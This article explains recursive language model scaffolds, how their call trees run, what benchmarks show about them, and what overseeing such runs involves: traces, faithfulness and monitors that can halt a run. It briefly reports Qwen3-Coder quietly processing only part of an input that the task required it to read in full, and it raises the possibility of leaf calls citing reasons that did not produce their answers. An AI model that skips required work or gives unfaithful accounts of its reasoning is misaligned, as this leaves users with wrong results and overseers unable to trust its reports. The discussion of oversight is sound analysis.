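# Recursive Language Models and the Oversight of Long Chains of Model Calls

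## What is a recursive language model, and what does overseeing one involve?

A recursive language model (RLM) handles a task by writing code that splits the input into pieces, starts new model calls on those pieces, and combines the results. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) named the design in *Recursive Language Models*. They wanted a model to be able to work through inputs far longer than it can read at once. We use the broader term "recursive system" for any arrangement in which one model call can start others on sub-problems. A single question may set off hundreds or thousands of calls in such a system, and overseeing it means finding out what it did, judging the result, and being able to halt it.

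### Why limited reading leads to splitting

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of about 1.33 tokens per English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can read in one call. *War and Peace*, at about 753,000 tokens, would fit in a single call to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill up to 922,000.

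A model's accuracy can fall as its input grows, even when the input fits within the context window. Researchers call this context rot, after *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications. Chroma tested 18 models on deliberately simple tasks, keeping the difficulty fixed while adding text. Performance fell as the input grew in every experiment.

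Why the extra text hurts is less clear. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and varied only what surrounded it. With random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence as filler, a model of 1.5 billion parameters kept an accuracy of at least 0.96 at every length. With similar statements in the same positions, some of which gave the river a different number, accuracy dropped to between 0.11 and 0.21. Liu's explanation starts from how a network distributes its attention over a text. The share that goes to the right statement is

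$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}},$$

where $s^*$ scores how well that statement matches the question and each $s_j$ scores another piece of the text. A thousand irrelevant tokens have low scores and add little to the denominator, while a handful of near-copies can halve the share. These were small models on one synthetic task, so the numbers do not carry over to large ones. The mechanism is still worth keeping in mind, because a stack of contracts or medical notes consists largely of near-copies.

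On plain retrieval, the newest models have closed most of the gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent on a test of finding hidden information in a million tokens, compared with 18.5 percent for the smaller Sonnet 4.5. In September the programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent on OpenAI's own eight-item retrieval test at 512,000 to a million tokens. Padding a prompt doesn't always hurt performance on harder problems either. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), lengthening a puzzle prompt from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 2.2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

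Models do worse on tasks where nearly every line of the input matters. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long lists of short texts, with questions such as which category occurs most often. Scores dropped as the lists grew, and most models scored below 50 percent at 128,000 tokens. On one part of the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured a score of 44 for GPT-5 at 131,000 tokens, less than half of its 272,000-token window. (GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models may well do better.) Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's effective window depends on the task, and that accuracy falls sooner when a task demands more work per line of input.

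Each item in the OOLONG lists is easy to label on its own. Bertsch and colleagues point out that a system could label every item in a separate call and then add up the labels with ordinary code. The basic case for splitting a task is that each call reads a short text, which models handle reliably, and a program does the counting without error. Short contexts are also cheaper to serve: Belcak and colleagues measured three open models and found that a 256,000-token window costs 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token as a 16,000-token window.

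A model's own reasoning can fill its context window, just as a long document can. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text stays in the context as they continue writing. A hard enough problem can therefore fill the window even when the question is short.

A network cannot split up its own input or start a second copy of itself, so the software around it does both. This software, usually called a scaffold and sometimes a harness, is ordinary code that decides what the model reads and runs what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues define the RLM as an "inference-time scaffold", meaning a scaffold used when running a model that has already been trained.

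### The call tree, with an example

Suppose a company has 300 supplier contracts of 4,000 tokens each and wants to know which allow termination without notice. Together the contracts come to 1.2 million tokens, which is more than GPT-6 Astra accepts but within the 10-million-token window that Chroma lists for Meta's Llama 4.

The root call receives the company's question and returns the final answer. In an RLM, the scaffold stores the contracts as a variable in a programming session, and the root call writes code to inspect them instead of receiving them as text to read. A sub-call is a call started by another call, and a leaf is a sub-call that starts no further calls. The call tree consists of all the calls in one run, each linked to the call that started it. Recursion depth is the number of levels of sub-calls that the scaffold allows below the root.

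At depth 0 there are no sub-calls. The root can search the contracts for a phrase such as "without notice" and print a few passages, but it will miss a contract that says "with immediate effect" unless it also searches for that. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, without sub-calls, one of their models had to fall back on keyword rules for questions that required reading every line.

At depth 1, the root's code splits the contracts into 30 batches of ten and sends each batch, with the question, to a sub-call. Each sub-call reads 40,000 tokens and returns the contracts that qualify.

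At depth 2, a batch call can make its own calls, as the root did. It sends each of its ten contracts to a separate call, collects the answers, and returns a list to the root. If all 30 batch calls do this, the total is 1 + 30 + 300 = 331 calls. This counts the root and each batch call as one call each, although any of them may take several turns of writing code and looking at the output.

| Depth allowed | Sub-calls in the example | Calls in all | Contract text per leaf |
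|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | no leaves |
| 1 | 30 batch calls | 31 | 40,000 tokens |
| 2 | 30 batch calls and 300 single-contract calls | 331 | 4,000 tokens |

The depth setting is a maximum. A root model allowed two levels may use only one, so the setting alone does not show how many levels a run used.

No call in any of these runs reads all 300 contracts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, states that in RLMs generally, no single call sees the full context. The root call approves the final list, but all it receives about contract 217 is a line or two from the calls below it. Dividing the input this way lets RLMs work on very long inputs, but it also creates most of the difficulty in overseeing them.

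The contract question does not need recursion. One model could read ten contracts, note the hits, clear its context and go on to the next ten. Replacing a model's history with a summary in this way is called compaction. Belcak and colleagues found that frequent compaction reduces strong models' accuracy only slightly on most of the tasks they tried. Zhang and colleagues object that compaction assumes some early details are safe to forget. That assumption holds when the model only needs to list hits. It would fail if the company asked which of the 44,850 pairs of contracts contradict each other, because any clause may matter to a contract that comes much later.

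### Three things called recursive

In the sense used so far, recursion happens in the scaffold. The model writes code that calls models, and software can count, log or refuse each call.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, instead use "recursive model" for a model that learns in training to write special tokens that open and close a sub-problem. When it writes a call, the current context pauses and the same model starts afresh on a context that holds only the sub-problem. When it writes a return, only the answer goes back to the paused context. A follow-up paper with an overlapping team illustrates this with the expression add(square(double(2)), 1) in arithmetic modulo 10. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is 6 modulo 10, and adding 1 gives 7. The final step needs only the 6, but an ordinary chain of thought would keep all the earlier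 working in the context.

That follow-up, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also calls these systems "recursive language models", although the two designs solve different problems. Yang, Srebro and Li note that their kind of recursion does not shorten the input that a call has to read. It helps with long reasoning from a short question, such as working through a game tree. Given the 300 contracts, a recursive model would still have 1.2 million tokens in its first context unless it had some other way to fetch them, such as the RLM's stored variable. The papers also count depth differently. Yang, Srebro and Li formally define a run without any calls as having depth 1, while Zhang and colleagues give it depth 0.

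The two designs differ in whether a call happens in code that a scaffold executes or in tokens that the model emits as part of its own text. Training does not distinguish them, because Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, on 1,000 recorded runs, to do better as the root of an RLM.

The word "recursive" has a third use, for looped networks, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before they produce a token. *LoopCD* (2026), for instance, mainly uses a model that has eight distinct layers and runs four of them 32 times, so that each token goes through 132 layers of computation. The loop passes along only numbers, so there are no sub-questions or returned answers for anyone to read. Papers do not always separate these senses of the word. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) discusses the RLM alongside the Tiny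 Recursive Model, a seven-million-parameter network that solves visual puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state.

All three differ from recursive self-improvement, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines as a process in which the improvements from one cycle of development add to the capacity for the next. An RLM can make a million calls without changing its underlying model.

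### The four tasks of oversight

Suppose the depth-2 run returns a list of twelve contracts, including number 217. Someone at the company has to decide whether to rely on that list.

They may first want to know which calls ran, what each one read, and what it returned. They can look for this in the trace, the stored record of prompts, code, outputs, variables and returned answers. Reading the whole trace is hardly practical, since the prompts of the 300 leaves alone contain all 1.2 million tokens of contract text, about one and a half times the length of *War and Peace*. But to see how contract 217 got onto the list, a reader only has to follow the tree from the root to the batch call for contracts 211 to 220, and then to one leaf, provided that the scaffold saved all three calls.

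It is harder to know why the model gave that answer. The leaf may have returned "yes" and cited clause 14 as the reason. The model may have 

based its answer on that clause, or it may have reacted to a heading that read "Immediate termination" and found a clause to cite afterwards. The trace could look the same in both cases. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which the recorded reasoning actually produced the answer. A complete record does not guarantee faithfulness.

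A person can check whether the answer is right without knowing the reasons behind it. A lawyer who opens contract 217 may find that clause 14 allows termination without notice only if the supplier becomes insolvent, and remove the contract from the list whether or not the leaf's explanation reflected its actual reasons. Checking the twelve listed contracts takes an afternoon, but mistakes among the other 288 are harder to find. If a leaf wrongly answered "no", nothing on the final list shows the mistake, and someone would have to read all or at least a sample of the contracts that the system was supposed to save people from reading.

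These three tasks can wait until the run is over, but a run that goes wrong has to be stopped while it is still going. That requires a monitor, meaning a person, program or model that reads the trace to find errors or unwanted behaviour, which can keep up with the run and interrupt it. Even a harmless run can make far too many calls. If the scaffold allowed a third level and every single-contract call made a separate call for each of twenty clauses, the run would grow from 331 calls to 6,331 without anyone deciding that the question was worth the money. Zhang and colleagues list exploding sub-call costs among the possible side effects of their design, and they describe how best to build guardrails for it as "highly underexplored". A limit on the number of calls would catch this failure, but not a run that stays within its budget while its sub-calls do something the user never asked for. Where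 sub-calls run in parallel, the scaffold must also cancel the calls already under way when the root is halted.

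## How does a recursive run work, step by step?

An RLM run alternates between a model that writes code and a programming session that executes it. Zhang and colleagues describe this loop in about ten lines of pseudocode, labeled Algorithm 1, in their December 2025 paper (revised May 2026). The 300 supplier contracts can illustrate the steps.

### The loop, line by line

The scaffold first opens a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a programming session that runs code piece by piece and keeps its variables between pieces. It stores the prompt there as a variable. In the contracts example, the variable holds 1.2 million tokens, and no model has read any of them yet. The scaffold then adds a function that starts a sub-call, so code in the session can call a model.

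Next the scaffold creates the history, the text that the root model reads at every turn. At this point it contains only metadata: the length of the prompt, a short prefix of it, and a note on how to access the rest. The metadata is the same size whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or ten million. The pseudocode treats the prompt as one string, but the working version separates the user's question from the long material that goes with it. Its instructions to GPT-5 include the material's type, total number of characters and chunk lengths, along with the name of the variable that holds all of it, `context`.

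Then the loop starts, and on each pass the model reads the history and writes some code. The REPL runs that code, which can change variables, start sub-calls and print text. The scaffold adds the code to the history, along with metadata about the printed output, which is again just a short prefix and a length. For example, a root that prints contract 1 in full gets back only its opening lines and a character count.

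For the contracts, the root might write this on its second or third turn:

```python
hits = []
for i in range(300):
    reply = llm_query(question + context[i])
    if reply.lower().startswith("yes"):
        hits.append(i)
print(len(hits))
```

The loop makes 300 sub-calls, but the root receives only one number. The replies that led to "yes" or "no" pass through the session and enter the root's context only if its code prints them. In this snippet, each new reply overwrites the last, so only the positions of the hits remain in a variable.

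Truncating the output this hard is meant to let the root take more turns before its window fills. If every turn adds at most $c$ tokens to a window of $K$ tokens, the root can take about $K/c$ turns. With GPT-5's 272,000-token window and 2,000 tokens a turn, that is 136 turns. This limit does not apply to the number of sub-calls within a turn. Truncation also pushes the root to store long intermediate results in variables, the only place they are kept whole.

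The run ends when the code sets a variable called `Final`, whose value the scaffold returns to the user. Because the answer is stored in a variable, it can be longer than anything the model could write in a single response. In one run that Zhang and colleagues show, the root's code assembled a list of 10,731 pairs of user IDs and returned it after printing only the first five.

Ending a run is less straightforward in practice than in the pseudocode. The root finishes by writing `FINAL_VAR` with the name of a variable, or `FINAL` with an answer it types out, and the scaffold has to distinguish both from intermediate text. Zhang and colleagues call this brittle, and report that a model sometimes submitted its plan as the final answer. In the runs they collected from Qwen3-Coder, a large open model from Alibaba, the model misused `FINAL` in 16 percent of turns and `FINAL_VAR` in 13 percent.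 An answer stored in a variable can also be longer than one typed with `FINAL`, which has to fit in the model's own output.

### A single call or a whole new loop

The function in the snippet, `llm_query`, sends a piece of text to a model and returns the reply. That model has no REPL and can't start further calls, so it is always a leaf. The instructions to GPT-5 put the model's capacity at around 500,000 characters and suggest, for example, giving it ten documents at a time. In the main experiments, GPT-5 was the root and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls.

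When the scaffold allows more than one level, the session also offers `rlm_query`, which takes a context and a question and runs Algorithm 1 from the start with a fresh REPL, a fresh history and its own sub-calls. The instructions recommend it for sub-tasks that need their own chunking or several steps of reasoning, and warn that it is slower and more expensive. In the depth-2 contract run, the root would use `rlm_query` for each batch of ten, and each batch call would use `llm_query` for single contracts.

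At the deepest permitted level, `rlm_query` silently becomes `llm_query`, but the root's code looks the same either way. Someone who sees `rlm_query` in that code therefore has to check the sub-call itself to know whether a second loop ran.

Either function pauses the code until a reply arrives. Zhang and colleagues ran all their main experiments this way, one call after another, and found it slow. For a separate set of reasoning puzzles, they used another implementation, which has a function that sends many prompts at once.

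### Three flaws in a similar design

Algorithm 2 in the same paper describes a scaffold that resembles an RLM but is much less capable. Each turn, the model chooses to run code, search external data, call another model or finish. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the whole result to the history. When the history outgrows the context window, the scaffold compacts it.

Zhang and colleagues mark three lines of Algorithm 2 as flaws. First, the history starts with the full prompt, so the prompt has to fit in the context window or go through lossy compaction before the work begins. An RLM's root instead has what they call a symbolic handle, and can write `context[217]` to pass that contract to a sub-call without reading or copying it. Second, the finishing action makes the model write out its answer, which means the answer cannot be longer than the model's output limit. Third, calling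 a model and running code are separate actions, so the model's code cannot call a model.

Zhang and colleagues consider this last restriction perhaps the most important of the three. It rules out what they call symbolic recursion, in which code inside the session can call a model on text that the code has assembled and store the result.

Suppose a model must write out each delegation, and a request such as "read contract 217 and report whether it allows termination without notice" takes 60 tokens. Requests for 300 contracts would take 18,000 tokens, which is long but feasible. Checking all 44,850 pairs of contracts for contradictions would take about 2.7 million tokens, and the replies would also be added to the history. With symbolic recursion, the root only adds one more `for` line to its program, so the text it writes hardly grows while the number of calls rises from hundreds to tens of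 thousands.

In practice, a model that has to write out each sub-call makes only a handful, but one that can put them in a loop can make thousands, whether or not the task needs them. For one question about a list of 3,182 short trivia questions, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that made a separate sub-call for every line. Zhang and colleagues report that it made hundreds to thousands of sub-calls for a simple task where GPT-5 made around ten. They added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions, with the example that processing 1,000 lines in chunks of five takes 200 calls instead of 1,000.

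The code that produced the answer in the trivia run also goes through at most 1,000 of the 3,182 questions, with a comment about doing more for better accuracy. The task forbade estimating, and the root could have read every line. The answer happened to be right. Symbolic recursion makes it easy to write a program that covers the whole input, but whether a run does so depends on the loop bounds the model chooses.

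### One run from start to finish

Query 74 of BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require combining facts from many documents, shows how little of its input an RLM may read. The question is about a township festival named after a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment. The festival began between 1995 and 2005, and its thirteenth anniversary included a beauty pageant. The task is to find the winner's first and last name. The input is 1,000 documents totalling 8.3 million tokens, and GPT-5 is the root model.

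On its first turn, GPT-5 wrote a keyword search with nine terms. Some came from the question, such as "festival" and "beauty pageant". The model added "dinengdeng" (a Filipino vegetable stew), "bagoong" (a fermented seafood condiment), "Agoo" (a town) and "La Union" (its province) after filling in a likely answer to the first half of the riddle from its training. The code took 0.158 seconds and involved no sub-call.

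For each term, the search returned at most five passages, with 400 characters on either side of the match. The total was at most 45 passages, or about 36,000 characters. At about four characters per token, that is 9,000 tokens, roughly 0.1% of the collection. The code also scanned the documents in order and stopped at the fifth match, so a search for a common word like "festival" never got past the first few documents that contained it, and the useful results came from searches for rare place names.

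A passage in the seventh document (index 6, since Python counts from zero) looked promising. On the second turn, the root sent that document and the question to a sub-call, stored the reply in a variable and printed it. The reply named Maria Dalmacio as the likely winner.

On the third turn, the root made two more calls to check its answer. The first asked the same document's text for four items and returned the year (2017), confirmation that this was the thirteenth festival, the pageant (Miss Agoo 2017), and the winner's full name (Maria Camille Dalmacio). The second received only that output and was asked to drop the middle name. The root then returned "Maria Dalmacio", which was correct. The whole run cost $0.079.

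The call that dropped the middle name did not test the answer, although Zhang and colleagues describe both calls as checks. It was not given the article, so it would have shortened a wrong name too. The other call did add something by linking the name to the thirteenth festival, as the question required, but it read the same document as the original sub-call. If that article had misprinted the winner's name, all three calls would have repeated the misprint.

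The tree for this run has four calls, and a person could read all of it in a few minutes. The run cost little because the question happened to centre on a rare name that the root could guess. No sub-call read any of the other 999 documents, which was fine here because one article was enough to answer the question. The contract question has no such name to search for.

### Recursion by special tokens

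The recursive model of Yang and colleagues makes calls and returns by writing special tokens in its own text, rather than through a REPL. A small piece of software responds to these tokens by pausing one context and opening or resuming another.

The contexts form a stack, and each one is called a frame. The model reads only the top frame, and the paused frames below it can be kept in ordinary storage until control returns to them. Yang and colleagues call the total length of all the frames global space and the length of the longest frame local space. Only local space has to fit in the context window.

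One example is a puzzle about scientists who may or may not join a project. It has five conditions, written here with letters for Alice, Carol and Eve: A or not C; C or not A; A or C; not A or not C; not C or not E. The model has to decide whether any combination of choices satisfies all five. It backtracks, which means it fixes one person's choice, follows the consequences, and goes back if they lead to a contradiction.

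| Active frame | Frames waiting below | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole puzzle | None | The model tries Alice joining and opens a call |
| Alice and Carol join | The frame for Alice joining, and the whole puzzle | The fourth condition fails, and the frame returns "No" |
| Whole puzzle | None | It now records that Alice joining gives "No", and the model tries Alice staying out |

The remaining branch also fails. If Alice stays out, the first condition keeps Carol out, but the third requires her to join. The puzzle therefore has no solution, and the model can conclude this in the root frame without the working of either branch appearing there. In this example, the software helps the model by repeating the original puzzle at the top of every frame and noting in the parent frame what each sub-problem was. In the basic version of the design, a parent receives only the answer.

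### What the theorem establishes

The central result of Yang and colleagues is that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which each frame needs exponentially less active context than a single chain of thought would. In their notation, for an input of length $n$ and any $S(n) \geq n$,

$$\mathsf{TIME}\big(2^{O(S(n))}\big) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}\big(O(S(n)),\, \infty,\, \infty\big).$$

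The left side is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps exponential in $S(n)$. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. The right side is the class of problems that recursive models can solve with local space proportional to $S(n)$ and no limit on depth or total tokens.

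Without recursion, a chain of thought needs a context that grows at a rate between the square root of the number of computation steps and the number of steps itself. For a trillion steps, the lower end of that range is about a million tokens, ignoring constant factors. The recursive version needs a context that holds the input plus an amount proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40.

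The proof simulates the machine without ever writing down its complete state. An ordinary simulation would record the tape and update it step by step. The recursive one instead defines three small functions that give, for time $t$, the machine's internal state, the position of the head, and the symbol in cell $p$ of the tape. Each function finds its value by calling the others for time $t-1$.

To find the symbol in cell 5 at time 1,000, a frame first makes a call to find where the head was at time 999. If the head was elsewhere, cell 5 cannot have changed, so the answer is the symbol it held at time 999. If the head was at cell 5, the frame makes calls for the machine's state and the symbol it was reading, then uses the machine's rules to find what it wrote. The calls go back to time 0, when the tape contains the input. Each frame holds only the input, a time, a few returned values and sometimes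 a position.

The theorem reduces the context needed but doesn't limit time or money. Because earlier results are forgotten, the frames keep working out the same facts, and the total number of calls can grow as fast as $4^T$ for a computation of $T$ steps. At 20 steps, that is about a trillion calls for a computation a person could do by hand. Storing each result for reuse would remove most of the waste, but that needs memory outside the frames, which the basic model does not have. The depth also grows with $T$, so the trillion-step computation could need a stack of about a trillion frames.

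The theorem also does not guarantee that a model will find the decomposition. The proof shows that some network exists whose weights carry out each small step correctly, using idealised attention and exact arithmetic, but it does not show that training would arrive at those weights. The proof also splits every problem mechanically by time step, which nobody would want to do in practice. A lawyer would split a contract dispute by clause or by party, and the theorem does not show whether a language model would choose such a split or choose it well.

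Yang and colleagues also prove that recursion to a fixed depth is no more powerful than summarising within one context, and they count the RLM among the shallow designs. This limits the RLM less than it seems to, because their bound counts all the text that a scaffold stores during a call, and an RLM's REPL can store far more than the model's window holds. A depth-1 RLM therefore has much more working memory than a summarising model with the same window. The result does apply to a model whose only memory is its stack of frames, and for such a model the depth of recursion matters.

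### What the experiments tested

Yang and colleagues supplied the decomposition in both of their experiments. They first fine-tuned a model with three billion parameters on puzzles like the one about the scientists, using traces from a standard backtracking algorithm. It solved 98 of 100 easy test puzzles, 95 of 100 medium ones, and 64 of 100 hard ones, which had more conditions than any in its training. Guessing would get 50 of the hard puzzles right. Much larger models given only a prompt, including GPT-4o, scored between 46 and 53 percent on the hard puzzles. This comparison does not isolate the effect of recursion, because only the small model was trained on worked solutions.

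In the other experiment, which separates them, Yang and colleagues trained a tiny network from scratch to work out who wins from a given position in 4×4 Go. The network learned an exact solver's proofs in three formats: one continuous chain of thought, a single context that erases finished work, and recursive frames. The network, the positions and the number of training updates were the same for all three. On new positions like those in training, the network reproduced the solver's whole trace 91.8 percent of the time with recursion, 73.4 percent with the chain of thought and 71.0 percent with erasing. On positions that needed much longer searches than any in training, the rates were 38.5 percent with recursion, 1.0 percent with the chain of thought and 5.6 percent with erasing. The longest context the network had to read was 54 tokens with recursion and 16,356 with the chain of thought.

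Those trace scores were easier to achieve because the network predicted each token from a correct history instead of its own earlier output. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested it on 256 positions where it had to continue from its own output. All three formats named the right winner at least 96 percent of the time. When the researchers counted an answer only if the moves leading to it formed a valid proof, the recursive format fell from 99.2 to 96.9 percent and the chain of thought from 96.9 to 81.6 percent, which means the chain of thought named the right winner without a valid proof on roughly one position in seven.

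This is good evidence that a network can follow a recursive procedure more reliably than a flat one, at least on a small board. It doesn't show how well a model does when it isn't given the procedure, as is usual for an RLM.

### Is this just sub-agents?

Anyone who has used a coding assistant may see little new in the RLM, because such tools already send parts of a job to sub-agents, which work in their own contexts and report back. Earlier research systems also let models decide when to call other models. ViperGPT (2023) has a language model write Python that calls other models to answer questions about images. THREAD (2024) lets a model spawn copies of itself on sub-tasks, and ReDel (2024) is a toolkit for building recursive systems of agents.

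Zhang and colleagues cite all three and say that these methods split up the task but cannot take an input longer than the underlying model's window. They add that THREAD and ordinary sub-agents lack symbolic recursion because the model writes out its delegations one at a time, so its output length limits how many it can make. They also discuss DisCIPL (2025), in which a model writes a program containing model calls, but does so in a single step and cannot repair the program after seeing the results.

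The reply is weaker against a system they do not cite, described in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In that system, a model writes code in a REPL, and the code can start child REPLs, each with its own model writing code. When code calls a function that does not exist, the system creates a child with that function's name, and the child works out the result and returns it. In the paper's toy example, a program loops over five pages of search results and calls a child for each page. That child loops over the items on its page and calls another child to judge each item. With ten items to a page, two short programs would request 50 judgements, which is symbolic recursion about a year before the RLM paper.

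Liu and colleagues also compared their system with THREAD on real shopping websites. In the harder tasks, the model had to go through the search results and add every matching product to the basket. Their system reached 39.6 percent of an expert's score and THREAD reached 0.0 percent, both using GPT-4o-mini. Liu and colleagues had to adapt THREAD to the task themselves, so the zero may partly reflect their adaptation. Their system's advantage still fits the argument about loops, and the comparison comes from a group with no stake in the RLM.

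Their system still differs from an RLM in how it treats long text. It prints what it observes into the REPLs, where the model reads it, although code can also fetch the latest observation as a string. The web pages were between 4,000 and 20,000 tokens long, so these tests didn't require text longer than a context window. A child that has run before also resumes with its old history instead of starting fresh. RLMs therefore have a narrower claim to novelty than "models that call themselves". Coding agents already kept data outside the window, and Liu and colleagues already put model calls inside loops. Zhang and colleagues put the user's own prompt outside the window and let looping code send any part of it to a model, in a scaffold meant for any task.

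Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the recursive model has precedents. In 1977 the computer scientist Walter Savitch described Turing machines that call themselves as subroutines, where each call has its own workspace and returns a result. Yang and colleagues say their own contributions are using recursion as a design principle for language models and proving that a transformer of fixed size can carry out every step.

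## What does recursion gain, and what does it cost?

Zhang and colleagues chose test tasks that differ in how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. In S-NIAH ("single needle in a haystack"), a model has to find one phrase or number in unrelated text. The work stays roughly constant whether the text has ten thousand tokens or a million, because there is only one thing to find. BrowseComp-Plus, the source of the festival question, also requires a fixed number of documents per question. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about a fixed number of files in a code repository.

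In OOLONG the work is linear, so a list twice as long has twice as many lines to label. Zhang and colleagues rewrote part of OOLONG to make a quadratic version, OOLONG-Pairs. Its 20 questions ask for every pair of entries that meets some condition. A list of $n$ entries has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the work.

GPT-5 on its own continued to do well on S-NIAH as the text grew longer, but it lost accuracy on OOLONG and, at shorter lengths, on OOLONG-Pairs. When GPT-5 was the root of a depth-1 RLM, its performance also fell with length, but more slowly. The RLM consistently outperformed GPT-5 alone only above about 16,000 tokens, so these results give little reason to use one on a short document.

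### Scores on long inputs

The main results for GPT-5, from the May 2026 version of the paper, are as follows.

| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
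| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

OOLONG-Pairs uses the F1 score, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that were listed. GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit in its context window, so that score does not measure its reasoning. Some CodeQA inputs did not fit either. The inputs for OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs did, so those two columns are the fairer comparison.

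OOLONG has only 50 questions here, so a score near 50 has a standard error of up to 7 points. The 12-point gain at depth 1 is modest evidence by itself, and the differences between depths 1, 2 and 3 are too small to interpret. On OOLONG-Pairs, the jump from 0.1 to 58.0 is far too large to be noise, even with 20 questions.

Zhang and colleagues report a median improvement of 13 percent over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. This is a relative figure (going from 50 to 60 would count as 20 percent), and Claude Code ran on a different model, Opus 4.1. OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant, ran on GPT-5, as the RLM did. The same calculation against OpenCode, with the prompt saved to a file, gives a median improvement of about 2 percent. The two systems score within four points of each other on three of the four tasks, so the case for RLMs over a good coding agent depends on the fourth,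 OOLONG-Pairs, at least with this model.

### How much comes from the sub-calls?

At depth 0, an RLM still stores the prompt outside the model but makes no sub-calls, so comparing depth 0 with depth 1 roughly measures what the sub-calls add.

Sub-calls add very little on BrowseComp-Plus, where GPT-5 needed a way to search the text. Storage alone raised GPT-5's score from 0 to 88.0, and adding sub-calls raised it to 91.3. OpenCode got the highest score in the table, 94.0, when it could search the documents as a file, and 0 when it received them as an ordinary prompt.

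The OOLONG benchmark provides the strongest evidence for sub-calls. The task involves sorting trivia questions into categories, which code alone can do only with crude keyword rules. With storage but no sub-calls, GPT-5 scored 36.0, eight points below its score when it read the list directly. Adding sub-calls raised the score by 20 points.

The OOLONG-Pairs results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues argue that information-dense tasks like this one can require sub-calls, yet an RLM with GPT-5 scored 43.9 without any, three quarters of its depth-1 score. The length of the answer may be part of the explanation. GPT-5 alone has to write out every pair, possibly thousands of them, while an RLM can generate them with a loop once it has the labels.

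Sub-calls help a model much less when it still has the whole prompt in its context window. Zhang and colleagues tested CodeAct, an agent that reads the full prompt and can run code, with a sub-call function added. It scored 40.0 on OOLONG and 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs, compared with 56.0 and 58.0 for the depth-1 RLM.

### When deeper trees help

Extra depth helped GPT-5 mainly on OOLONG-Pairs, where its score rose from 58.0 at depth 1 to 76.0 at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder's results were more mixed.

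| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, well below its score without a scaffold. On CodeQA, each added level of recursion lowered its score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder often writes code that fails to run, and at depth 2 the sub-calls also write code, so they fail in the same way.

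That explanation leaves out BrowseComp-Plus, where going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised the score by 23 points with the same error-prone model. Zhang and colleagues say deeper recursion makes Qwen3-Coder worse on average, but its average over the four tasks only falls from 43.0 at depth 1 to 41.8 at depth 2. The large effects are on single tasks and in opposite directions. These results provide no rule for choosing the depth for a new task, so someone setting one up would have to try several.

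Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 did much better on OOLONG when the system prompt included worked examples, even when an example was unrelated to the task. Runs often recovered from a bad first attempt at splitting the problem, but that attempt still affected the final score.

### What a run costs

At depth 1, the RLM cost an average of $0.43 per OOLONG question, about three times the $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. Compared with GPT-5 alone, it cost about twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs and slightly less on CodeQA. On BrowseComp-Plus it averaged $0.99 per question, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all of the input would cost between $1.50 and $2.75. The RLM is cheaper there because it leaves most of the documents unread.

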